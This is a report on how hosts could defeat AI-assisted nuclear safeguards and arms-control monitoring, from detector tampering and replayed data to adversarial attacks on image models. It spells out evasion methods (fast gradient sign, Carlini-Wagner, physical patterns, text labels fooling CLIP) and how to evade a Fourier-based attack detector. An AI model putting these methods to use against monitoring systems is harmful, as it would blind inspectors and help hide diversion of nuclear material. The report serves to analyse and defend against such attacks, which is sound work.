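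Both governments could accept this partly because the equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors authenticated it mostly by checking that the count rose near a known neutron source, and did little or no testing for hidden changes to the software. A future treaty that counted individual warheads would need devices that measure much more. Those devices would have more software that a host could alter and would collect more secret information that could leak.

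Designers have tried to make such devices simple enough for both sides to understand. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a radiation-measuring system around a type of processor from the 1970s, which is far easier to examine than a modern chip. The two sides can also build several identical copies, choose at random which one to use, and take some of the others apart. This deters tampering only if a cheat can't predict the choice and the examiners can recognise tampering. A neural network inside the device would make authentication and certification harder, because nobody can read millions of learned weights the way an engineer reads a short program.

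### Testing a detector for hidden changes

Vavrek and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a test that treats the whole device as a black box. Since the late 1980s, programmers have looked for bugs by fuzz testing, or feeding random inputs to a program to see whether it crashes. In differential fuzz testing, they give the same random inputs to two versions of a program and compare the outputs. The Berkeley team applied this method to a physical detector, comparing its outputs before and after it had been in the host's hands. The test covers hardware, built-in software, settings and borrowed software libraries all at once. Checking only the main program's code would miss a change to a library it uses.

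The team used a small caesium-137 source and a sodium iodide detector, a four-inch cube similar to one in an existing system for measuring nuclear weapons. The inspector takes 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, randomly changing settings such as the amplification every time, and keeps the sequence of settings secret. After the host returns the device, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares each new spectrum with the earlier one taken at the same settings.

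Radioactive decay is random, so two spectra never match exactly even when nobody has tampered with anything. The team therefore calculated how far each pair differed relative to chance:

χ²/ν = (1/*J*) × Σ (*p* − *p*′)² / (*p* + *p*′)

Here *p* and *p*′ are the old and new counts in one energy channel, and the sum runs over all *J* = 1,024 channels. A result near 1 means chance can explain the difference, and a much larger result suggests something has changed. If a channel records about 400 counts, two runs without tampering will typically differ by about 28, which contributes 28² / 800, or roughly 1. Tampering that adds 10%, or 40 counts, raises that channel's contribution by about 40² / 840, or 1.9.

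The team then tested attacks that a cheating host might use. In one, hidden code duplicated 10% of the counts, but only between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the inspection, so that a weapon with a tenth of its gamma-emitting material removed would appear complete. The inspector set the computer's clock randomly, along with other settings, which triggered the code at the wrong times. As a result, 38 of the 100 repeated measurements crossed the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none on the untampered system.

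In the other attack, the code added or dropped counts to keep the total near an expected figure. Changing the detector's settings altered the total, so the code made corrections when there was nothing to hide, and 70 of the 100 measurements set off the alarm. For this attack the team had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted with its environment. Even then, the first measurement on the untampered system set off a false alarm, which the team thinks the detector's startup may have caused.

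These results show that the method can catch simple tampering in a laboratory. The team ran both sequences in the same place within a few hours, but a real detector might travel abroad and return months later, and this type of detector is sensitive to temperature. The demonstration also used an ordinary desktop operating system, which would be unlikely to be certified for use near warheads. Some warhead-measuring systems deliberately have almost no settings to vary, and others protect secrets by reducing the whole result to a few bits, which leaves little to compare.

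Detection also depends on the test triggering the hidden code. Vavrek and colleagues point out that code which acts only when the detector measures weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would stay dormant during a test with a caesium source. A test can also miss code that runs only at certain times. Their clock settings came from a three-hour period, and the code was active for one of those hours. If they had drawn the settings from a whole week, each measurement would have had a 1 in 168 chance of falling in the active hour, and all 100 would have missed it about 55% of the time.

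Equipment already in the field also has no trusted baseline. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, tried comparing a suspect detector with a separate "golden copy" that never leaves the inspector's laboratory. They used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, and one detector dated from 1985 or earlier. The units differed so much that comparisons without tampering mostly scored between 3 and 15, so a simple threshold no longer worked. But the tampered measurements stood out clearly when the team plotted the scores against the pulse width setting and inspected the graph by eye.

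That is encouraging for older equipment, but the hidden code in this experiment duplicated half the counts, five times the share in the earlier timed attack. The team has not yet shown how small a change the comparison can detect, or tested it on damaged detectors, which could look tampered with.

### Deceiving an intact device

A host can also change the device's surroundings instead of the device itself, for example by placing shielding in front of a radiation detector. The seals stay intact, and testing the device will not reveal a fault.

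An underground cavity can weaken the seismic signal from a nuclear test. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear explosion, named Sterling, in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity muffled the signal by a factor of about 70. The seismometers accurately recorded the weakened vibration, but an AI model may misclassify such a signal as noise or a mining blast. Sterling was an experiment, and no state is known to have hidden a test this way. Digging a cavity large enough for a bigger explosion would be difficult and might attract attention.

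This type of deception would often mislead a human analyst too, unlike small changes to an image's pixels that exploit the quirks of one model. Retraining the model on more examples may not help, because the evidence it needs never reached the sensor.

### Altering data in transit

Once data leave the device, digital signatures provide most of the protection. A camera that signs its images holds a secret number called a private key. For each frame, it calculates a short fingerprint of the file and uses the key to turn it into a signature. The agency holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If somebody changes even one pixel in transit, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. A signature does not hide the image, so an agency that wants to keep the footage confidential also has to encrypt it.

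A valid signature proves where the data came from, but not that the scene was genuine. A host could put a large photograph of an undisturbed fuel pond in front of a safeguards camera and then remove fuel behind it. The camera would record the photograph, sign the image and send it to the agency. The signature would be valid because the file is exactly what the camera recorded. A model trained to spot casks would find none, and the inspector might never open the image. Checking the signature would not expose the trick, but a second camera or a broken seal could, and the first camera would probably also have recorded somebody setting up the photograph.

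In *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, a paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, Idaho National Laboratory researchers Plachinda and Reyes (2022) consider how altered data could affect AI. Their example is a digital twin, a computer model of a facility or process that helps analysts sort the large amounts of data arriving remotely. An attacker between the facility and the agency could intercept and change the data, so that the model's predictions no longer match what the plant is doing. A state could use this to hide the diversion of nuclear material.

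They proposed a testbed, part computer and part physical equipment, to explore the threat. Their argument shows that the attack is plausible, but not how often it would work. Properly signed data would defeat the basic version. To get around the signatures, the attacker would have to obtain the key, change the readings before the device signed them, or find an unsigned data stream. An attacker who succeeded could send any readings that the model would classify as normal. If the agency later used the altered records for training, the damage would outlast the attack.

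### Replaying old data

Signatures alone don't stop an attacker from recording genuine data and sending them again later, because last month's picture of a quiet storage hall still has a valid signature today. To prevent this, designers include the time or a running number in the data that the device signs. The agency can also send a fresh random number for the device to include in its signed reply. Timestamps work only if nobody can reset the device's clock, and a random number requires a two-way connection, which many isolated cameras lack.

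Replay is especially effective against a model that looks for departures from normal, such as the Sandia algorithm trained only on footage of normal activity, because the replayed data are normal and came from the same sensor. However, an exact copy can be detected because it matches the original too closely. On the Berkeley team's measure, two genuine spectra should score near 1, and an exact copy would score 0. A careful attacker could add artificial noise to avoid detection.

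The documented case of replay is Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010. It sabotaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant, and experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analysed the code and found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It played them in a loop while it interfered with the valves and raised the pressure in the centrifuges, so operators would have seen normal values on their screens.

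Stuxnet also combined several of the other methods. As Vavrek and colleagues note, it replaced a library in the Siemens control software with a malicious copy, much as their test attacks replaced library functions. The attackers signed some of its files with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so the signatures were valid.

Stuxnet targeted the plant's control system, and no replay attack on IAEA equipment has become public. The agency's cameras at Natanz, which were separate from the infected system, recorded workers removing large numbers of centrifuges, according to a 2011 Washington Post report. The cameras could not reveal the cause, but they showed that something had gone badly wrong at a plant whose own instruments had been reporting normal readings.

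### If the signatures themselves are weak

Digital signatures are useful only while nobody can calculate the private key from the public one or forge a signature some other way. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing AI models it had not yet released, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, not in a faulty program. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and say they do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms.

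Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat, and puts more weight on being able to switch algorithms quickly than on trusting any one of them.

The blog post *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes several outsiders' guesses about which algorithms the problem affects. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key algorithms. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, but that RSA might still serve as a stopgap.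 Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed these guesses.

It is also unknown whether the weaknesses let an attacker forge signatures, read encrypted messages or both, how much computing power this would take, whether anyone else has found them, and whether any monitoring device uses the affected algorithms. If a safeguards camera did use one, and forgery were practical, an attacker could produce false frames that passed the agency's check without touching the camera. An enclosure that erases the camera's keys when opened would not prevent this.

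A valid signature on an archived frame from 2019 would no longer prove that the camera produced the frame that year, since somebody could have forged the signature in 2027. Copies that the agency had kept in secure storage since 2019 would remain good evidence, but recordings that had stayed with the host for years would be much more doubtful.

The agency could re-sign its existing files with a post-quantum algorithm, which would show that each file existed in its present form on the date of signing. This could not expose earlier forgeries or restore the secrecy of encrypted footage that an outsider had already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, and a host might worry about this even if every signature remained secure.

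Replacing the algorithm in a monitoring device may also take longer than updating an office computer. The host may want to certify the new software, which would give it another chance to inspect the device. In the meantime, a government accused on the basis of signed data could cite the announcement and claim forgery, whether or not anyone could forge that type of signature. There is no public evidence that anyone has used these weaknesses against monitoring data.

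### Stopping the data

Cutting off the data is the crudest method and usually the easiest to notice. A model cannot flag a frame it never receives, so much depends on how the software handles missing data. If it treats missing frames as showing no activity, a blackout will look like a period without events, but if it raises an alarm at every gap, inspectors will spend their time on ordinary power cuts and network faults. In a seismic network, losing a station also makes weak events harder to detect and locate.

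Engineers have worked for decades to make transmission more reliable. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* describes research, published in 2000 and 2001, on whether the test-ban treaty's network of 321 monitoring stations could use reliable multicast, which sends the same data to several recipients at once and makes sure that all of them receive it. This can protect against some failures in transmission, but it can't help when a station stops sending.

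Several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data to Vienna in August 2019, after an explosion on 8 August at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The explosion killed several people and released radiation, and US officials linked it to a nuclear-powered missile. The stations at Dubna and Kirov went silent on 10 August, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on 13 August. The station operators reported communication and network problems, while a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Some stations came back later that month and began to transmit the missing data.

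The timing made many people suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone switched the stations off. Late data can fill a gap in the record, and signatures can show that the data came from the station. However, the data arrive too late to serve as a warning, and the delay gives a host time to tamper with anything the station has not yet signed.

The war in Ukraine cut off data from the IAEA's monitoring systems at Chernobyl. The agency reported the loss in March 2022, about two weeks after Russian troops seized the site. The plant then lost its outside electricity for several days. Russian forces left at the end of the month, IAEA technicians later travelled to the site, and data transmission resumed within about three months of the interruption. The agency reported finding nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern. The recovery depended on the agency being able to return, check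 the equipment and examine the nuclear material in person.

The agency has had much less success in Iran since February 2021, when Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring under its 2015 nuclear deal. Arms Control Today reported that cameras continued to record, but the recordings stayed in Iran, and the agency would receive them only if the parties restored the deal. This arrangement was meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). After it expired in June 2021, inspectors could no longer service the equipment or replace the storage media, so even an untouched camera would eventually run out of space.

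The IAEA also lost a recording from the Karaj workshop, where Iran removed four cameras after the apparent sabotage attack that June. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact, according to an IAEA report described by Bloomberg (2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, so the agency could not recover its recording. Arms Control Today reported that Grossi doubted the storage unit had simply vanished. An explosion could have destroyed it, or somebody could have taken it.

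In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate can no longer be restored. Even if inspectors counted every centrifuge Iran showed them, they could not establish how many others it had made without monitoring.

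The agency kept track of Iran's enriched uranium for longer, because inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants until the Israeli attacks of June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, fairly close to weapons grade. It then lost continuity of knowledge of this material too. A year later, the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

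The agency has been using commercial satellite images as a partial substitute. In early 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked for access. However good the software that analyses it, an image can show a truck at a tunnel but not whether the truck is carrying uranium. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan the day before the attacks, or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

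By then inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, which they last visited in September. Iran told the agency that talks on resuming other inspections could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Inspectors may still be able to recover some of the lost knowledge about Iran's uranium by weighing and analysing whatever they find. In RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026), Matthew Sharp, a former US official now at MIT, discusses a plan to dilute the highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. If inspectors measure the material before it is diluted, they can calculate what the product should be and check it. If Iran dilutes it alone and hands over the product, they will find it much harder to work out how much there was at the start. Any shortfall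 from the 2025 estimate could then be uranium buried under rubble, an error in the estimate, or material that Iran had kept back.

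## How can an image be altered so that a trained model misreads it?

In an evasion attack, somebody carefully changes the input to a model so that it gives the wrong answer. This can work even when the camera is intact and its signed frames arrive on time. Farrell (2023), in *Evasion Attacks*, a short Sandia briefing for the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that the attacker needs a way to get data into the model and must avoid raising an alarm, since discovery ends the attack. The change can be digital, such as new pixel values in a file, or physical, such as tape on a stop sign.

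### Crossing a boundary

An image classifier calculates a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Training divides this space into regions, such as "cylinder" and "no cylinder", with a boundary between them. For images of 720 by 720 pixels, the space has more than half a million dimensions, so there are many directions in which a boundary might be close to a given image.

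Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "cylinder" if the total is above zero. The image has 500,000 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. If somebody changes every pixel by one level at random, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.7. An attacker who knows the weights can instead darken the pixels with positive weights by one level and brighten the others by one level. Every change then lowers the total, which falls by 500. A person would notice neither alteration. Because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, testing a model with random noise is a poor way to predict how it would perform against an attacker.

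The boundaries of a neural network are curved, so the best direction in which to alter an image differs from image to image. Attackers find it from the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's weights and reduce its error. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack, instead adjusts the pixels in one step to increase the error. Short, La Pay and Gandhi (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, a Sandia report, describe a picture of a horse that their network recognised with 86.66% probability. After the attack, the network classified the picture as a bird with 100% probability, although the two versions look almost identical.

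### The Carlini and Wagner method

A single step often changes the image more than necessary. Ideally, the attacker wants the smallest change that works. If *x* is the original image, *d* is the change and *C* is the model's answer, the problem is:

minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *C*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *C*(*x*)

This assumes that the model classified the original correctly. The size of the change, ‖*d*‖, is usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Every pixel must also stay within the normal brightness range.

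The problem is hard to solve directly because the model's answer flips suddenly from right to wrong, without any sign that the attacker is getting closer. In 2017 the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a method that replaces the yes-or-no condition with a quantity that shrinks gradually:

minimise ‖*d*‖² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *d*)

The ‖*d*‖² term keeps the change small, while *f* measures how far the model still is from a wrong answer. In a common version, *f* is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, or zero if the result is negative. If the model gives the correct label, "cylinder", a score of 6 and the next highest, "beer keg", a score of 2, *f* is 4. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal.

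The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If *c* is too small, the image hardly changes and the model still reads it correctly, while a value that is too large makes the model misread the image but may leave visible changes. The program therefore tries different values of *c*, adjusting the pixels in many small steps each time, and keeps the smallest change that makes the model misread the image.

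Short and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Their network classified 91.91% of the original pictures correctly. The fast gradient sign method cut accuracy to 14.98%, and a version that applies it repeatedly while limiting the total change cut it to 46.80%. The Carlini and Wagner method cut it to 10.60%, about what random guessing would achieve. These figures depend on the settings of each attack, so they are not a general ranking of the attacks.

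The team found no reliable defence against a wide range of such attacks. It recommended against using machine learning where an adversary might tamper with the inputs, or at least training the model on attacked images if it had to be used there. Taken literally, the first recommendation would rule out most AI tools for verification.

### Sandia's tests on nuclear images

Other researchers at Sandia tried the Carlini and Wagner method on images relevant to inspectors. Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022), in *Deep Deception*, a presentation on AI and safeguards, used a model that recognises hyperboloid cooling towers, the tall curved towers found at many power plants. After a nearly imperceptible change to one image, the model no longer recognised a tower. A change to another image made the model detect a tower where it had previously detected none. The method can therefore cause both missed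 detections and false alarms.

In *Deep Deception*, a 2023 follow-up to a longer Sandia study with the same main title, Farley and Katinas attacked images from a public set called Limbo. Limbo has about a million computer-generated pictures of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The set includes 30-inch cylinders, which carry uranium enriched to up to 5%, and 48-inch cylinders for natural and depleted uranium. It also has propane tanks, beer kegs and other round objects that a model might confuse with them. Since a computer draws each scene, it can label every object exactly.

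Farley and Katinas report that the attack made a "highly accurate" model misclassify every image in the subset they chose, although people could not see the changes. They also succeeded with segmented images, which contain more than one target object. Such images are closer to a real storage yard, where an inspector may want to count the cylinders. An attack that removed just one cylinder from the count could matter more than one that made the model misread the whole picture.

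Their summary doesn't give the model's accuracy before the attack. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* gives figures for other models trained on Limbo. Ten models were tested on detecting 48-inch cylinders in new computer-generated images. More than 87% of the images they flagged contained one, and they flagged more than 85% of the images that did.

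Real photographs were much harder, even without an attack. Models trained to find single 30-inch cylinders, with other round objects as counterexamples, found only about 35% of the relevant photographs, and only about 58% of the images they flagged were relevant. The researchers had not tuned these models, and models designed to locate objects missed fewer. But people easily recognised the cylinders in either type of image, which suggested to the researchers that the models were relying on features that people ignore. This may also partly explain why changes that people can't see have such a large effect.

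The 100% success rate is not very surprising, because the Carlini and Wagner method uses the model's own gradients, can alter any pixel and can keep increasing *c* until the answer changes. The result shows that pictures of nuclear equipment are as vulnerable as pictures of horses. To use the method, a host would still have to obtain the model, or a good substitute, and get the altered pixels into the agency's system.

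### How much the attacker has to know

An attack is "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the model and "black-box" if the attacker can't see inside it. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, alter an image to fool it, and hope that the same image also fools the real model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, measured how much this knowledge matters. They trained a simple network that classified 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method.

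| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping all this information secret raised the model's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the attacker trained the substitute on heavily blurred pictures, to imitate a different sensor, the model's accuracy rose slightly further, to 20%. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary with the model and the data. The test also used tiny pictures sorted into ten classes, which are very different from images of a fuel pond. Still, it suggests that an inspectorate should not rely on secrecy alone.

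Some of the information an attacker could use may not be secret. Anyone who registers for a free account can access Limbo, and its documentation page *Adversarial Images* offers a trained classifier and images that fool it. These help researchers study attacks, but an inspectorate that trained a cylinder detector only on Limbo would be using data its adversaries also had. The host of a monitored facility knows the facility's daily routine and could film it to train a substitute model.

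A host would find it harder to learn whether an attack had worked. Farrell notes that attackers can refine their attempts by querying a model many times, and lists limits on queries as a defence. A safeguards host normally can't send pictures to the agency's review software and see the results. It might still be able to refine an attack slowly by using the inspectors' questions, because a question about a particular afternoon suggests that something flagged that afternoon's footage.

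The attacker also has to fool the model more than once. Suppose a camera takes a picture every five minutes and a cask is in view for an hour, or 12 frames. If the model reads each attacked frame correctly 18% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it misreads all 12 is 0.82¹², or about 9%. If the attacker has full knowledge, the model reads only 8% of frames correctly, and the chance rises to 0.92¹², or about 37%. But frames from a fixed camera look alike, so an attack that fooled the model once would be more likely to fool it again. A stronger attack like Sandia's, which succeeded on every image, might make the model misread every frame.

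### Altering the file

Digital signatures are a serious obstacle to this kind of attack on a safeguards camera. The attacker would have to change the pixels before the camera signs the frame, or after the agency has checked the signature and before the model reads the file.

The second route has a precedent in medicine. In the Sandia talk *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Eugenio (2024) describes research in which malicious software on a hospital's network intercepts a patient's scan and adds a computer-generated lung cancer. According to Eugenio, the researchers proved that this attack is realistic, but it requires the attacker to get software onto the hospital's network. Zhang and colleagues left this route out of their military scenario, assuming that an adversary would have to attack from outside. They noted that anyone inside the network could do far more damage than altering a few pixels.

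An intruder who could edit frames might paint the cask out of the picture, which would fool a human reviewer as well as the model. With an invisible change, anyone who opens the frame can still see the cask. The main advantage for the intruder is that the image still matches other records, such as footage from a second camera, so there is less evidence of tampering to find unless someone checks the model's reading of that frame.

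Files without a trusted signature are easier targets. A company could slightly alter the photographs on its own website so that a program searching for nuclear equipment missed them, while customers noticed nothing odd. The company wouldn't need to break into the agency's systems, because the agency's software collects the pictures itself. Small changes to pixels are often fragile, though, so copying, resizing or compressing the pictures might spoil the effect. A later section covers wholly fabricated images.

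### Altering the scene

A host can avoid the signature problem by changing the scene that the camera or satellite records, for example by adding a pattern to it. The camera then signs a true picture of a scene designed to fool the model. But the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and the host can no longer adjust each pixel separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Jeep standing in for a valuable military target. They printed colourful patterns designed to confuse object detectors, attached them to the Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three models tested. When the team added the patterns to the images digitally, the models detected almost nothing. The printed patterns interfered with detection at some heights, but stopped working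 above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them.

Stickers are harder to use against satellite imagery because the sharpest commercial satellites record about 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a sticker one metre square would cover only about 11 pixels. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an effective pattern might have to be at least as large as a football field, which would be practical only for targets that rarely move.

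Nuclear facilities rarely move, so a state could in principle paint a pattern on a roof or yard to make a model misread images of the site. An analyst who saw the image would wonder why the pattern was there, but it might still work if the model's output led analysts to skip the image.

The RAND team also calculated that if a pattern fooled the model in 99% of video frames, the model would still spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This is less reassuring for satellite monitoring, because a model that received one usable image a week and was fooled at the same rate would take an average of 100 weeks to get one right.

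Radar images require different methods, such as the use of metal corner reflectors, which are cheap and appear as bright spots in the image because they send a strong signal back to the satellite. Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors, each a foot wide, to radar images of military vehicles. The model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57% to 32% when the reflectors were at the centres of the vehicles, but did not change when the team scattered them at random. After the team retrained the model on images with centred reflectors, its score recovered to 56%.

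The reflectors would also attract attention, since analysts know bright spots are usually man-made. A radio transmitter, by contrast, can add false detail to a radar image and deceive people as well as software. This would matter for Morić and Korda's proposal to count bombers by radar, although a host that had agreed to help with the count would have trouble explaining the transmitter.

In a possible real case, satellite images from 2023 showed Russian bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were a crude protection against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane. Russia's purpose is uncertain, and there is no public evidence that the tyres fooled a system used for verification.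 The example still shows that a disguise against software can be cheap and need no mathematics, even if a person can recognise the bomber at once.

Decoys instead make a model report something that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues did not test decoys, but mention them as a way to cause a flood of false alarms like the one discussed earlier. In arms control, a host could also use decoys to make an inspector lose track of which objects were real, as it could before AI. A decoy meant for a model may need only the few features that the model relies on, rather than the convincing appearance needed to fool a human analyst.

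The same idea extends to X-ray scanners. *X-Adv* (2023) describes physical objects designed to make screening software miss prohibited items. The researchers imaged such objects with a commercial security scanner and released the images as a test set for other detectors. Airport scanners differ from those used on cargo at borders or nuclear sites, but in both cases whoever packs the container also controls what lies next to the item of interest.

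A host trying to fool an indoor safeguards camera would avoid many of the obstacles in RAND's drone test. The camera is close and fixed in place, and the host knows its exact field of view. A pattern therefore has to work from only one angle and distance, in lighting that the host may control. No public test has shown that such an attack works against a safeguards review tool, but RAND's aerial results don't prove that it would fail.

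### Newer vision models

Most of these experiments used fairly small networks trained for one task. The newer safeguards tools described earlier build on large vision models, and some, such as FatCat, also connect pictures with text. These models were trained on far more varied images and may be more accurate on images taken from an odd angle or in poor light, but this does not make them immune to deliberate changes.

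*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) presents an attack designed to cause false alarms in filters that screen pictures and text for unsafe content. The researchers took 100 ordinary pictures of streets, rooms and common objects from each of two standard sets, and kept those that a filter called Llama Guard 3 Vision judged safe. They also collected unsafe pictures from several categories, including violence. Their method alters a harmless picture so that the model's internal description of it resembles those of the unsafe collection as a whole, whereas some earlier methods imitate a single unsafe picture.

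Similar attacks might affect safeguards tools that build many small classifiers on one large vision model. Each classifier depends on the large model's description of the image, so a change that distorts this description could mislead several of them. It is unclear how many would fail, because the classifiers look for different things. If anyone can download the large model, an attacker can also study most of the system without stealing anything.

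Models that connect pictures with text can also be misled by writing in the image, and this attack requires no calculation. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and their CLIP model identified the apple as an iPod. Developers have had years to work on this problem, but shipping containers, drums and casks normally carry writing, so an inspector who searches footage by typing a description should still know whether the tool is responding to the object or to its label.

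### Do real attackers need this?

Eugenio calls most of the early research on evasion unrealistic. It typically assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could change any pixel by any amount, as long as people didn't notice. Eugenio adds that an attack on a machine-learning system might not need adversarial machine learning, and cites a 2022 paper, *"Real attackers don't compute gradients"*.

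RAND's audio tests support this view. Zhang and colleagues used a model that identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. A Carlini and Wagner attack on the recordings reduced this to 70%, but adding static reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. These cruder methods also took less effort. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool models that transcribe speech, not ones that identify speakers. The report concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies.

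This conclusion is convincing for satellite monitoring. A host that wants to hide equipment can put it under a roof or cover, or move it when no satellite is overhead, without knowing anything about the model. A calculated pattern is harder to make and easier to notice.

Crude methods are less attractive inside a monitored facility, because a reviewer would easily notice a sheet over the lens or a failed lamp, and either might set off a software alarm. A host might prefer something that looks ordinary but makes the model skip the frame. The host would also have time to prepare, unlike the military attacker in RAND's scenario, who has to hide a moving target from an enemy's sensors.

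But a failed attempt could expose the host, because the agency would have signed pictures of the real activity and whatever odd pattern the host had used, and could re-examine them years later with a better model. A host that can't test its attack on the agency's actual software wouldn't know how likely it was to fail. Physical evasion of an indoor camera is therefore plausible but unproven, and probably less likely than simple obstruction or a false explanation. Altering unsigned public images is easier and less risky, because a company can always say that it edited a photograph for its website.

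### Would the Fourier detector survive?

Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a countermeasure that uses the fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation that separates an image into coarse and fine patterns. A smooth wall produces mostly coarse patterns, and a sharp edge or speckled surface adds fine ones. A change that is invisible in the image can leave unusual traces in these patterns, which a detector can look for before the model's answer is accepted.

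The summary of their work says the method can detect attacks, but it gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. In other researchers' tests on standard image sets, Fourier-based detectors have scored up to about 90% against simpler attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Those results don't show how well Sandia's detector finds the smaller changes made by the Carlini and Wagner method. The false alarm rate would also matter. If the IAEA's cameras took 400,000 pictures a day, as in the earlier estimate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would give inspectors 4,000 extra pictures to check every day.

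An attacker who knew about the detector could try to defeat it along with the model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods that other researchers had proposed. They considered attackers who didn't know that a detector was present, attackers who knew what type it was, and attackers who knew all its parameters. With full knowledge, the attacker can add a third term to the earlier formula:

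minimise ‖*d*‖² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *d*) + *k* · *g*(*x* + *d*)

Here *g* measures how strongly the detector reacts, and *k* is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The Fourier transform is a smooth calculation, so the attacker can work out how each pixel affects the result and adjust the image accordingly.

Work on other kinds of data shows that attackers can control these traces. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2024), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes an attack on series of readings taken over time. The attack consists mainly of frequencies already present in the original data, and attackers do not need to recalculate it for each input. According to the report, such attacks are easy to create digitally but much harder to carry out in the real world.

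A capable attacker who knew how Sandia's detector worked could therefore probably evade it, although this is an inference from attacks on other detectors and other data. The detector could still catch careless attackers, and it might force a careful one to make larger changes or give up on some images. Keeping its details secret would help, but if it ran inside the camera, a host that had to certify the monitoring equipment might insist on seeing them. Running the detector on the agency's own computers would avoid this.

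Other defences also have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues considered training several models on separate parts of the data, so that an inspectorate could replace a model if somebody stole it. Three models trained on a third of the data each scored 10–12% under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it. Scrambling the pixels before the model read them made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%. The team also suggested checking images at several scales, which seems more practical for overhead pictures because a printed pattern that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

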